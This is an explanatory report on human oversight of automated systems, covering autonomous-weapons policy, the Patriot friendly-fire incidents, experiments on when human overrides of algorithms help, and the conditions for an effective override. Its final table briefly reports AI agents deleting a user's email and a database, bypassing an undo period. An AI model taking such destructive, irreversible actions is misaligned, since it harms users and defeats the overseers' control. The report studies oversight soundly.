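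On 5 June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the directive within 90 days and a review every year. The deadline passed on 3 September, but the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version. Senator Ruben Gallego has warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire and civilian harm, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Congress may also act. Liang's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that a Senate committee approved provisions in June that emphasise human judgement but also urge the military to "maximize uses" of the technology.

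### Authorising, vetoing and ending an attack

An operator can authorise an attack, veto it or end it once it has begun. These powers differ most when the operator does nothing.

| Power | If the operator does nothing | Where the directive provides for it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorise | The weapon does not attack | Semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets an operator has selected | The operator may select the wrong target |
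| Veto | The weapon attacks | Operator-supervised autonomous weapons | The operator may not be able to judge the target in time |
| End | The attack continues | Operator-supervised weapons, and the general rules on deactivation | Hits that have already happened stand |

An operator can authorise an attack without looking at each target. Under the directive, an operator who picks out a particular formation of enemy tanks has selected a "specific target group", and the weapon may then find the individual tanks itself. Choosing a model of tank is not specific enough, so a weapon that searches for any tank of that model counts as autonomous. Some homing missiles count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can call them back after launch.

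The directive applies a version of the timing condition to supervised weapons by requiring that the operator be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This fits awkwardly with the exemption for time-critical attacks, in which the operator has the least time. The most likely reading that reconciles the two is that the operator may be unable to prevent a first mistaken shot but must be able to prevent a series of them.

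### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen. In both cases the software had classified the aircraft as a missile.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, judged the classification criteria far too broad because they covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world, not just the threat from Iraq. The battery sent an electronic query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but received no reply, probably because the Tornado's equipment had failed. The battery's full communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its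 crew had a limited picture of the airspace.

The crew had about one minute to decide, and fired. The board found that the crew had followed the rules for self-defence and that their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system. It also found that if they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

On 2 April, Patriot software mistook a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala for a ballistic missile. According to *Army of None* (2018), by the defence analyst Paul Scharre, crews had kept their launchers on standby as a precaution after the Tornado's loss. When the false missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" to prepare for a possible engagement. The system was in automatic firing mode, so it fired without waiting for a separate order and killed the pilot, Nathan White.

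The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in a 2005 report. It credited the system with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles but found its largely automatic operation poorly suited to the conditions of the war. It recommended better identification of friendly aircraft and better sharing of information between air-defence units. It also recommended more operator involvement and control, which would require changes to software, displays and training.

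The board also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, against nine ballistic missile engagements. Suppose the software detects all nine missiles and mistakes only one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile:

false alarms = 41,000 × 1/10,000 = 4.1

share of alarms that are false = 4.1 / (4.1 + 9) ≈ 31%

Even if software classified 99.99% of friendly sorties correctly, nearly a third of its missile alarms would be false. Operators need to know this before they learn to trust its alarms.

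Having people decide whether to fire did not protect the Tornado's crew. The Patriot crew needed evidence independent of the system's classification, or a reason to wait. At Karbala, the officer apparently did not know that an order to prepare would also be an order to fire. Both cases also show a weakness in restricting a weapon to equipment targets, because a system that mistakes a crewed aircraft for a missile will treat it as equipment.

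### Why a veto can be meaningless within seconds

Suppose, using invented figures, that a radar detects a ballistic missile 60 kilometres away, approaching at 1.5 kilometres a second. It will arrive in 40 seconds. If the system needs 10 seconds to track and classify it, and the interceptor needs 15 seconds to reach it, the operator has 15 seconds left to decide. If six missiles arrive together, she has 2.5 seconds for each. She can press a button in that time, but she cannot call another unit, check a flight plan or wait to see whether the object turns.

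Requiring an operator's approval before the system fires would not solve this problem, because the missile would get through while the system waits for it. A veto has a similar drawback, because a mistaken veto may kill the people the system is protecting. An operator with no evidence of her own will reasonably follow the software almost every time.

Supporters of autonomous defences therefore offer limits set in advance as the form of human control. Before activating the weapon, a commander decides what kinds of target it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. A simple model shows why area and time matter:

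expected mistaken attacks = civilian objects per km² per hour × area × hours × chance of misclassifying each

Suppose two civilian vehicles an hour enter each square kilometre, and the weapon misidentifies 1% of them as targets. If it searches 10 km² for half an hour, it encounters 10 vehicles and would wrongly attack 0.1 of them on average. If it searches 100 km² for a day, it encounters 4,800 and would wrongly attack 48. Tighter limits on area and time prevent most of these errors without anyone having to intervene.

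Limits set in advance work only if the commander can predict both the surroundings and the weapon's behaviour. This is easier around a warship in open sea than in a town, where a bus may enter the area a minute after activation. In *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross warns that users likely will not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where. This is a strong objection to a drone that searches a town for hours, but a weaker one to a battery that fires only at objects on a ballistic path towards it, provided it classifies them reliably. Limits can also be too loose, as the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were.

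### Promises about nuclear weapons

Governments have been more willing to promise human control of nuclear weapons. In 2022, the United States, Britain and France pledged to keep humans in control of, and involved in, all actions critical to informing and executing decisions on nuclear use. On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

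These are political commitments with no provision for inspections, and a later government can abandon them without breaking a treaty. The US-China statement does not define human control. It covers the decision to use the weapons but does not specifically address the systems that warn of an attack or recommend a response. Either country could let AI judge whether a radar track is an incoming missile and still comply with the statement, as long as a person gave the order to launch.

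The 2022 pledge is broader because it includes the actions that inform a decision. In September 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was a false alarm and reported it as one. A leader who has only a machine's assessment and minutes to respond has the authority to refuse but few grounds for doing so.

Domestic rules can be more specific, but governments can withdraw those too. In October 2024, the Biden administration issued a framework that barred US agencies from using AI to remove a human from actions critical to informing or executing the president's nuclear decisions. The framework accompanied National Security Memorandum 25. NSPM-11 rescinded that memorandum along with "associated guidance", which appears to include the ban, but the White House also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex, either of which could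 restore it. Separately, the US defence act for 2025 states a policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out the president's nuclear decisions.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In early 2026, the Pentagon and Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, disagreed about whether a supplier may set limits on military use. According to Human Rights Watch (2026), Anthropic ruled out the use of its models in weapons that select and engage targets with no human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current AI models were not reliable enough for such weapons. He accepted that the weapons might eventually prove critical to national defence, and did not claim that a machine must never decide to kill.

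The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for any lawful purpose. It said it did not want AI weapons that operated without human involvement, but it objected to a supplier deciding the matter. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and the Pentagon soon signed an agreement with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

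The Pentagon's argument about authority is reasonable, because commanders answer to an elected government and soldiers could die if a company withdrew a system during an operation. NSPM-11 later required agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or block an AI system on which US forces depend. But a use can be lawful without being technically safe, and a developer may know about weaknesses in its model that a commander does not.

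Under "any lawful use", the limits on the system also depend largely on the Pentagon's own policy. The contract wording OpenAI published bars its system from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. If the Pentagon weakened Directive 3000.09, this prohibition could cover fewer cases without any change to the contract. Human Rights Watch says a Pentagon memo of January 2026 apparently removed the requirement for appropriate human judgement. That is disputable, since the official quoted by NOTUS still treated the directive as current policy.

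### Whether a machine may take the decision to kill

One position, based on human dignity and accountability, is that a machine must never decide to kill. A practical argument for keeping a person at the point of attack is that they might notice that a soldier is surrendering or that a child has entered the area. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* (Edwards, 2026) reports that Türk also wants to prohibit systems that humans cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

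The opposing position is that the law of war should judge weapons by their results. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians and must not cause civilian harm that is excessive for the attack's military purpose. If a machine met these duties more reliably than a tired gunner, requiring a human step could lead to more civilian deaths. Missile defence is the clearest case for machine speed, because delay can kill everyone aboard a ship. However, claims that autonomous weapons reduce civilian harm need evidence from realistic conditions, and armed forces publish little of it.

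A ban on weapons that target people would leave most missile defences lawful. The need to intercept a missile in seconds therefore does little to justify a drone that hunts people through a town, where an operator may have time to check the target. Jamming is a better military argument for autonomy there, because an enemy who cuts the radio link also removes the operator's power to authorise, veto or end the attack. But an armed force could program the drone to break off when it loses contact, and accept that some missions will fail.

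### The UN talks after the 2026 meetings

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose 128 parties decide by consensus. A group of government experts finished three years of work on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that the group's final text describes what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, affirms that compliance with international law requires human control and judgement, and restricts systems that cannot comply.

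In a joint statement of September 2025, 42 states called for "meaningful human control", according to The Cove, an Australian Army website, while the United States prefers "appropriate levels of human judgment". In March, Al-Monitor (2026) reported on a draft that combined the two ideas in a compromise, "context appropriate human judgment and control".

Russia, the United States and some other states also insisted on cuts. The final text no longer refers to ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability or traceability. Removing the references to predictability and reliability seems the most serious change, because states that offer limits set in advance as a form of human control need weapons that behave as their commanders expect within those limits.

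By September, 76 states supported moving to negotiations on a binding treaty, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. Edwards reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counts 130 countries that favour a binding instrument in principle and about a dozen that oppose one.

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November and ended early on the 21st without agreeing to negotiate a treaty. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), relaying a *Guardian* report, describes a weaker mandate "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that may carry no legal obligations. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Russia blocked formal negotiations and that talks will continue until 2028. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the outcome to both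 US and Russian opposition.

A single party can block agreement again in 2028. Supporters of a treaty could instead negotiate outside the convention, as states did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China have joined neither treaty, and a new one would bind them only if they joined.

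## Experiments on whether human overrides improve decisions

Overriding an AI system improves decisions overall only if the errors people correct outweigh the ones they introduce. The evidence is mixed. In one study, child-protection workers in Pennsylvania noticed some of a faulty tool's mistakes. In another American study, most bail judges made worse decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. Much seems to depend on how accurate the system is and whether people have relevant information that it lacks.

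### The break-even point

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 5% are wrong. Its overseer catches 60% of the errors and wrongly overrides 3% of the correct outputs. The provider then improves the system so that only 2% of its outputs are wrong, while the overseer's two rates stay the same.

| | 5% wrong | 2% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the system makes alone | 50 | 20 |
| Errors the overseer fixes | 30 | 12 |
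| Correct outputs she spoils | About 28 | About 29 |
| Errors that remain | About 48 | About 37 |

The overseer barely improves on the first version of the system and nearly doubles the errors of the second. This is because the second version gives her fewer errors to find and slightly more correct outputs to wrongly override, not because she is worse at her job.

Let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of wrong outputs the overseer corrects, and f the share of correct outputs she wrongly overrides. If both kinds of error cost the same:

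net gain per output = e × c − (1 − e) × f

break-even error rate = f / (c + f)

For this overseer, the break-even rate is 0.03 / 0.63, or about 4.8%. If the system errs less often than that, her overrides do more harm than good.

The two kinds of error rarely cost the same. Let M be the cost of leaving an error in place and F the cost of a false override:

break-even error rate = (f × F) / (c × M + f × F)

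A benefits agency might reasonably treat a wrongful refusal as ten times worse than a few weeks' overpayment. The break-even rate for overriding refusals then falls to about 0.5%, so the same overseer is well worth having even when only 2% of refusals are wrong. If a false override is five times as bad as an uncorrected error, the break-even rate rises to 20%.

The formula treats c and f as fixed, but an overseer who rarely sees errors may stop looking for them. Her knowledge may also fall behind the system's. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022), a mathematical analysis, concludes that limits people place on an algorithm's output usually add nothing if the algorithm keeps improving while their knowledge does not.

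### Call workers who noticed wrong scores

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began giving staff on its child-abuse hotline a risk score from 1 to 20 to help them decide which calls to investigate. If the model scored a child's risk of removal from home at 18 or more, the screen showed a "mandatory screen-in". A worker then needed a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

A software fault made some database queries return zeros, so workers sometimes saw the wrong score. Researchers could not ethically have shown workers wrong scores on purpose. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, examined 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction and compared the scores workers saw with those they should have seen.

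Workers investigated 66% of all cases marked as mandatory, including 57% of those marked by mistake. They did better when the score was too low. Among cases with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. The investigations supported these choices, as more than half of the investigated families whose scores were too low went on to receive services, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range.

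These workers often went against the tool even when they needed permission, unlike the Polish job-centre advisers, who almost never changed a profile. They could hear the caller's account and open the records behind the score, and they had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether staff who learn the job with the tool already in place would do as well.

The study shows that people can notice a system's errors in real work, but not that they catch most of them. Workers investigated more than half of the wrongly marked families, and many of the scoring errors were small. The corrected score is also only a prediction, so a worker whose decision didn't match it could still have been right.

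In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) report a later randomised trial of a similar tool in a Colorado county, with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five social workers could consult the tool's score for some reported families but not others, and were free to ignore it. Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children whose teams could consult the score, although the teams investigated the same share of families in both groups.

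The teams' notes suggest that the tool drew their attention to changes in a family's circumstances, which the score did not capture. They did not simply investigate more of the children with high scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams with the tool did better than the algorithm would have done alone. They used statistical modelling for this estimate because the law and practical constraints ruled out a group in which the algorithm decided by itself. The trial is strong evidence for giving workers the tool, but its evidence for letting them overrule it is weaker because it relies on this modelling.

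### Judges who overruled risk predictions

When deciding whether to release a defendant before trial, American judges often use an algorithm that predicts misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 bail judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of its recommendations to detain.

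These overrides are hard to assess because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. The researchers relied on the court's nearly random assignment of cases to judges. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, so their cases show how often such defendants miss court or face a new arrest. From these rates, they estimated what would have happened if the algorithm had released the same share of defendants as each judge did. If a judge released 83 defendants out of 100, for example, they compared her results with those from releasing the 83 with the lowest scores. A judge therefore looks worse on this measure only if she releases the wrong people, not if she is just more lenient than the algorithm.

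On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, while the remaining 10% did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges would have done better by overriding it at random. Angelova and colleagues reported the same findings in the version published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025.

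The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the weaker judges, and for defendants with similar observable characteristics. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and money, which the algorithm did not consider, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were more likely to have worked in law enforcement, and they detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

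These judges had less to add than the hotline workers did. They usually decided before the hearing, based on a report that contained the algorithm's recommendation, and the hearing generally lasted under five minutes. The report included some facts the algorithm did not use, such as signs of mental illness, but most judges used them badly.

The result depends on counting only misconduct, the one thing the law allowed these judges to consider. A judge who released a father so he could keep his job might have made a defensible choice that the measure counts as a mistake. A court also could not reliably reserve overrides for the best tenth of its judges, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise.

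Public pressure does not seem to improve judges' decisions. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing a contested election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote, with little change in misconduct. Showing judges a score does not necessarily change much either. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a randomised trial of another pretrial tool that had little overall effect on judges' decisions or defendants' behaviour. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in the courts, gives the sample size as 1,891 and concludes from the result that the technology is far from transforming criminal justice. The trial is limited evidence for such a broad conclusion because, as Grimon and Mills point out, it evaluated only one judge.

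### Teachers who let harsh grades stand

The hotline workers and judges had to assess uncertain risks. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether experts would correct an error that was easy to see. The researchers showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise graded 5 out of 10, along with a list that marked each of the five answers right or wrong. In the harsh version, four answers were right, so the fair grade was 8. In the lenient version, only one was right, so the fair grade was 2. The researchers told a randomly chosen group of teachers that a colleague had given the 5, and told the rest that an AI had. Each teacher then entered a grade.

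| Planted error | Average distance from the fair grade: colleague's mark | Average distance from the fair grade: AI's mark |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points too harsh | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 3 points too lenient | 1.9 points | 1.8 points |

The label made no significant difference to lenient grades. For harsh grades, the AI label widened the gap by an estimated 0.30 points, or 22%, after adjusting for differences between teachers. The raw averages differ by only 0.20 points, about 14%. Both increases are fairly small compared with the error teachers made without the AI label. When they thought a colleague had given the harsh grade, their own grades still missed the fair grade by nearly half as much as the planted grade did.

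The effect of the label was clearest among teachers who were under 51, held postgraduate degrees or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so this is only tentative evidence against choosing overseers for their enthusiasm about AI. The researchers suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. That explanation is weak because, even in the harsh version, teachers on average rated the AI grader as less able than the human one.

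If the asymmetry holds elsewhere, an agency can't rely on a single figure for how often its staff catch software errors. Staff might correct overpayments more readily than wrongly refused claims, although the refusals do more harm. But the experiment used one exercise and one size of error, and the answers didn't affect any real students. The researchers are developing training to help teachers challenge AI outputs, according to Monash Business School's *AI blind spot*, but have not yet reported whether it works.

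### Explanations that made screeners agree

Having the AI explain itself might help people spot faulty reasoning. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 228 evaluators, who screened 48 proposals from MIT Solve, a programme that supports social innovation. The evaluators were 72 experts and 156 community screeners, according to an earlier paper on the experiment, *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2024).

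In one experiment, one group of screeners evaluated proposals without AI, a second saw the AI's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and a third saw the recommendation with a written rationale. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially when it recommended rejection. The rationales made screeners follow the AI's recommendations more often but did not improve the quality of their decisions compared with recommendations alone. Screeners seemed to treat a persuasive, consistent story as evidence that the recommendation was right. Some evidence also suggested that the rationales led them to reject more unconventional proposals with high potential.

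The 2025 paper reports that both groups with AI outperformed the group without it. *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), citing a later version of the study, reports an improvement only for the group given bare recommendations, and suggests withholding rationales in screening altogether. In both accounts, the rationales brought no benefit over the bare recommendations.

Explanations can also lead people to override an AI more often. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* describes an experiment in which an AI predicted from short biographies whether someone was a teacher or a professor. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when its explanation highlighted words such as "he" or "she" instead of words about the job. They suspected gender bias, but these overrides were no more accurate than the others.

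It may make sense to withhold an AI system's reasons from people who screen proposals, because a fluent argument for rejecting a proposal mainly gives them a reason to stop checking. Withholding them would be a poor rule for a benefits office, where a claimant who is given the reasons can check which tax record the software used.

### Limiting how often people may override

If people override an AI too freely, an organisation can limit how many overrides they can make. *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms* (Zhao, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested this at a Chinese company with more than 59,000 smart vending machines, where an AI decided how much of each product to stock. The researchers randomly divided 553 workers into three groups. The first could not override the AI, the second could override it freely, and the third could reduce the planned stock of at most two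 products per machine.

| Workers' right to override | Change in inventory | Change in sales |
|---|---|---|
| Free | −1.95% | −1.19% |
| At most two reductions per machine | −1.28% | No harm |

Carrying less stock saves money, but an empty slot loses sales. Under the limit on overrides, workers kept about two-thirds of the saving without losing sales. If they had made fewer overrides of the same quality, about two-thirds of the lost sales should have remained too, so the limit apparently led them to choose their overrides better. Zhao and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a separate statistical analysis. Experienced workers gained most from the limit.

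This experiment provides the cleanest evidence on overrides because it randomly assigned the right to override and included a group without it. It also shows that a ban on overrides would waste workers' knowledge of local demand, which the AI lacked. A ban may also discourage people from using a system. *Putting a Human in the Loop* (Oxford Law Blogs, 2024) reports an experiment in which including a human made people more willing to use automated decisions, even though it made the decisions less accurate.

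A limit on overrides has a serious drawback when missed errors cause serious harm. The overseer in the opening example faces 50 wrong outputs in 1,000. Even if a hypothetical limit of 20 overrides made her much more selective, she would have to leave at least 30 of those errors uncorrected.

| | Free overrides | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Errors fixed | 30 | 18 |
| Correct outputs spoiled | 28 | 2 |
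| Errors left in place | 20 | 32 |
| Total cost if both kinds of error cost 1 | 48 | 34 |
| Total cost if an error left in place costs 10 | 228 | 322 |

The limit is better when an uncorrected error is as bad as a false override, and much worse when an uncorrected error is ten times as bad. The two policies perform equally well when an uncorrected error is a little over twice as bad.

*Budgeting Discretion* (2026) analyses how someone should spend a fixed number of overrides over time. An override is worth using only if the gain today exceeds the expected value of saving it. When a few cases offer very large gains, such as moving a family out of immediate danger, the best strategy is to let modest errors stand and save overrides for those cases. It also finds that caseworkers use overrides more readily when places in a programme open up.

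Saving limited overrides for exceptional cases works only if people can recognise such a case and still have an override left when it arrives. A nurse who had used her last override could not stop a dangerous dose the next day. A hospital could limit routine adjustments, but it should never limit the power to stop a treatment that appears dangerous.

### Asking a second person when human and AI disagree

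Other proposals change when people see the AI's answer, or whether they see it at all. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, although information about the patient's background did. The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the predictions and their own judgments as independent evidence, when the two partly overlapped. The researchers recommend that, unless radiologists can correct these mistakes, most cases go to either a radiologist or the AI, and rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

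*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), a follow-up on online fact-checking, found that people also made less effort when the AI was confident. Its method automates some cases and offers people assistance only in selected others.

The hybrid confirmation tree keeps a person in every case but hides the AI's answer. One person and the AI judge the case independently. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person decides. For a yes-or-no question, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, give its accuracy as:

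accuracy = pH × pA + pH × (1 − pA) × pH + (1 − pH) × pA × pH

Here pH is the chance that a person is right and pA the chance that the AI is right. The first term covers cases in which the first person and the AI are both right. The second covers cases in which only the first person is right and the tiebreaker agrees with them, and the third covers cases in which only the AI is right and the tiebreaker agrees with it. If people are right 80% of the time and the AI 90%, the tree is right 92.8% of the time and needs a tiebreaker in 26% of cases.

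The tree overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. If each person is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, they would correct 64% of the AI's errors (0.8 × 0.8) and wrongly overrule 4% of its correct answers (0.2 × 0.2). By the break-even formula, the tree improves on the AI only if the AI is wrong more than 0.04 / 0.68, or 5.9%, of the time. If the AI is right 98% of the time, the tree would lower accuracy to about 95%.

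Berger and colleagues tested the tree on ten existing datasets with more than 41,000 human judgements, on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting faked videos and predicting rearrest. They combined answers that people had given without AI and compared the results with the answers of people who had received AI advice. The tree was more accurate in every dataset, by 4.45 percentage points overall. It needed a tiebreaker in 22% to 49% of cases. It beat AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons and did worse in three, all on fake hotel reviews, where people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

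The tree did better because it followed the AI more often when the AI was right. People who disagreed with correct AI advice changed their minds only 34% of the time, while the tiebreaker sided with the AI 71% of the time. The tree was worse at catching the AI's errors. When the AI was wrong and the first person disagreed with it, people who saw its advice kept their correct answer 80% of the time, but the tiebreaker rejected the AI's answer only 47% of the time. The cases that misled the AI evidently misled many people too, so the formula's assumption of independence is optimistic.

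The AI was right in 77% of cases. Compared with advice, the tree raised accuracy by 10.4 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 11.9 points when the AI was wrong. In 100 cases, that means about eight fewer correct AI answers were overridden and about three more AI errors went uncorrected. On these rough figures, the tree is the worse choice if an uncorrected AI error does more than about three times as much harm as an overridden correct answer.

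The tree also takes more work than a quick check, because someone has to judge every case from scratch. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026) finds that the tree still needs fewer people than a majority vote among humans. Senior staff could act as tiebreakers, since they would see only the disputed cases. Berger and colleagues worked with recorded answers, so a clinic would need to test the tree with its own staff, under its own time pressure.

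### Rare errors and severe harm

The vending and screening results apply best to frequent decisions where mistakes cause modest losses of similar size. A vending company can accept a few empty slots if its total sales hold up, but a hospital can't make up for a fatal dose by slightly improving a thousand others. The vending company can also tell from its sales within days whether an override was wise, while a screener may never learn what a rejected proposal would have achieved.

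Experiments of this size can also miss rare errors. If a system makes a catastrophic error once in 10,000 outputs, a study with 3,002 decisions has about a 26% chance of including one. Researchers can plant errors, as they did with the teachers, but people who see errors often may watch more closely than people who have seen none for a year. *Man and machine* calls for studies that follow override behaviour over longer periods.

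The finding that people defer to a wrong AI probably generalizes better. Digital Health Insights describes a July 2026 study in *PLOS Digital Health* in which medical professionals assessed a treatment for a fictitious disease. They tended to trust the AI's wrong classifications of patients even when the results they saw contradicted those classifications. The Colorado trial comes closest to severe harm in real work because the tool helped staff protect children from the worst 1% of outcomes, though people made the final decision whether or not they had the tool.

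When errors are rare, the break-even formula depends heavily on how harmful an uncorrected error is compared with a false override. Suppose one output in 10,000 is wrong, and the overseer still catches 60% of errors and wrongly overrides 3% of correct outputs. For every 10,000 outputs, she fixes an average of 0.6 errors and spoils 300 correct outputs. Leaving aside any moral reason for wanting a person to decide, her overrides are worthwhile only if an uncorrected error does at least 500 times as much harm as a false override. A nurse who pauses an infusion for two minutes to check a dose could easily meet that condition, because a needless pause usually does little harm and a wrong dose can kill. A missile-defence operator probably could not, because a mistaken veto can lead to as many deaths as a mistaken launch.

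## What makes an override reachable and effective

An override prevents harm only if a person notices the error, can reach the control, and has the authority and time to use it. The control also has to work while the system is failing. In each of the following cases, someone had some kind of control, but at least one of these conditions was not met.

| Case | Who held the control | Time available | What could be restored | What blocked its use |
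|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child Benefit suspensions | HMRC staff | None for claimants before payments stopped | The arrears | Staff had too little information to spot errors |
| Robodebt | Department officials | Years | The money | Officials corrected single debts but kept the method |
| Polish job profiles | Advisers | About five minutes per interview | The profile | Written justifications and disapproving managers |
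| US nursing-home coverage | Insurer's staff and physicians | About a day for a patient to appeal | The payment, but not care the patient went without | Targets tied to the prediction, according to press reports |
| Boeing 737 MAX | Pilots | Seconds | Nothing after impact | Competing alarms, and a cutout that disabled the easiest correction |
| Insulin pumps | The user | Minutes, until the dose is complete | None of the delivered insulin | Sleep, locked settings and faulty safeguards |
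| Agent deleting email | The mailbox owner | Minutes | Possibly the emails | The stop command went to the agent itself |
| Agent deleting a database | The hosting company | Almost none | All the data | The agent's route bypassed the undo period |
| Patriot battery | The crew | About a minute | Nothing | No evidence independent of the software |

Lack of time explains only some of these failures. The 737 MAX pilots had only seconds to respond, and more authority would not have helped them. Robodebt officials, however, had years, and a Polish adviser whose manager had forbidden changes would not have benefited from more time.

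An override prevents harm only if all five conditions hold, so their probabilities multiply. Suppose an overseer notices 90% of errors, can reach the control in 90% of those cases, and so on through all five conditions. She then prevents the harm in 59% of cases (0.9^5). If she can use her authority only 20% of the time because her manager objects, the figure falls to 13%, and improving the other four conditions cannot raise it above 20%. An organisation should therefore fix its weakest condition first.

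*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) summarises a framework by Sterz and colleagues that requires an overseer to have the means to intervene, enough knowledge, control of her own conduct (she isn't exhausted or drunk, for example) and the intention to do the job properly. The list usefully includes motive, which the five conditions leave out. But it has no separate entry for time or for a control that fails along with the system, which matter most in the aircraft and email cases.

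### Noticing the error and reaching the control

*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) condenses 168 recommendations into 18 design guidelines for software, which Microsoft publishes. Several help people notice errors. The system should make clear how often it may be wrong, let users see why it acted as it did, and offer options or do less when it is uncertain what the user wants.

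A system's reasons help only if the overseer can check them against evidence. TechDispatch points out that an explanation may describe how a system handles routine cases without revealing that the system cannot handle the present one. The briefing cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for invented patients. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited but easily understood explanation. An overseer's screen should therefore show the underlying evidence, such as the tax record or the sensor reading, and flag cases unlike those the system usually handles.

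The most detailed rules for reaching a control come from factories. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), the international standard ISO 13850, requires that a person be able to trigger an emergency stop with a single action. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide by a maker of emergency-stop switches, reproduces clauses that require a stop at every operator's station unless a risk assessment shows that it is unnecessary. Entrances and loading areas are other likely places. A hand-operated stop should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. The button is red, on a yellow background where practicable, and should carry no text, because someone who can't read a label may hesitate.

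The nearest software equivalents are Microsoft's guidelines that people should be able to dismiss an unwanted service and correct a wrong result easily. Applying them in high-stakes settings requires care. In the paper presenting the guidelines, one example of good dismissal is a shopping feature low on the page that users can scroll past, but a dosing alarm that a nurse could scroll past would be dangerous. Amershi and colleagues had 49 design practitioners test the guidelines on 20 products, including music recommenders and voice assistants. This is reasonable evidence that the guidelines are relevant to consumer software, but not that they help an overseer prevent serious harm.

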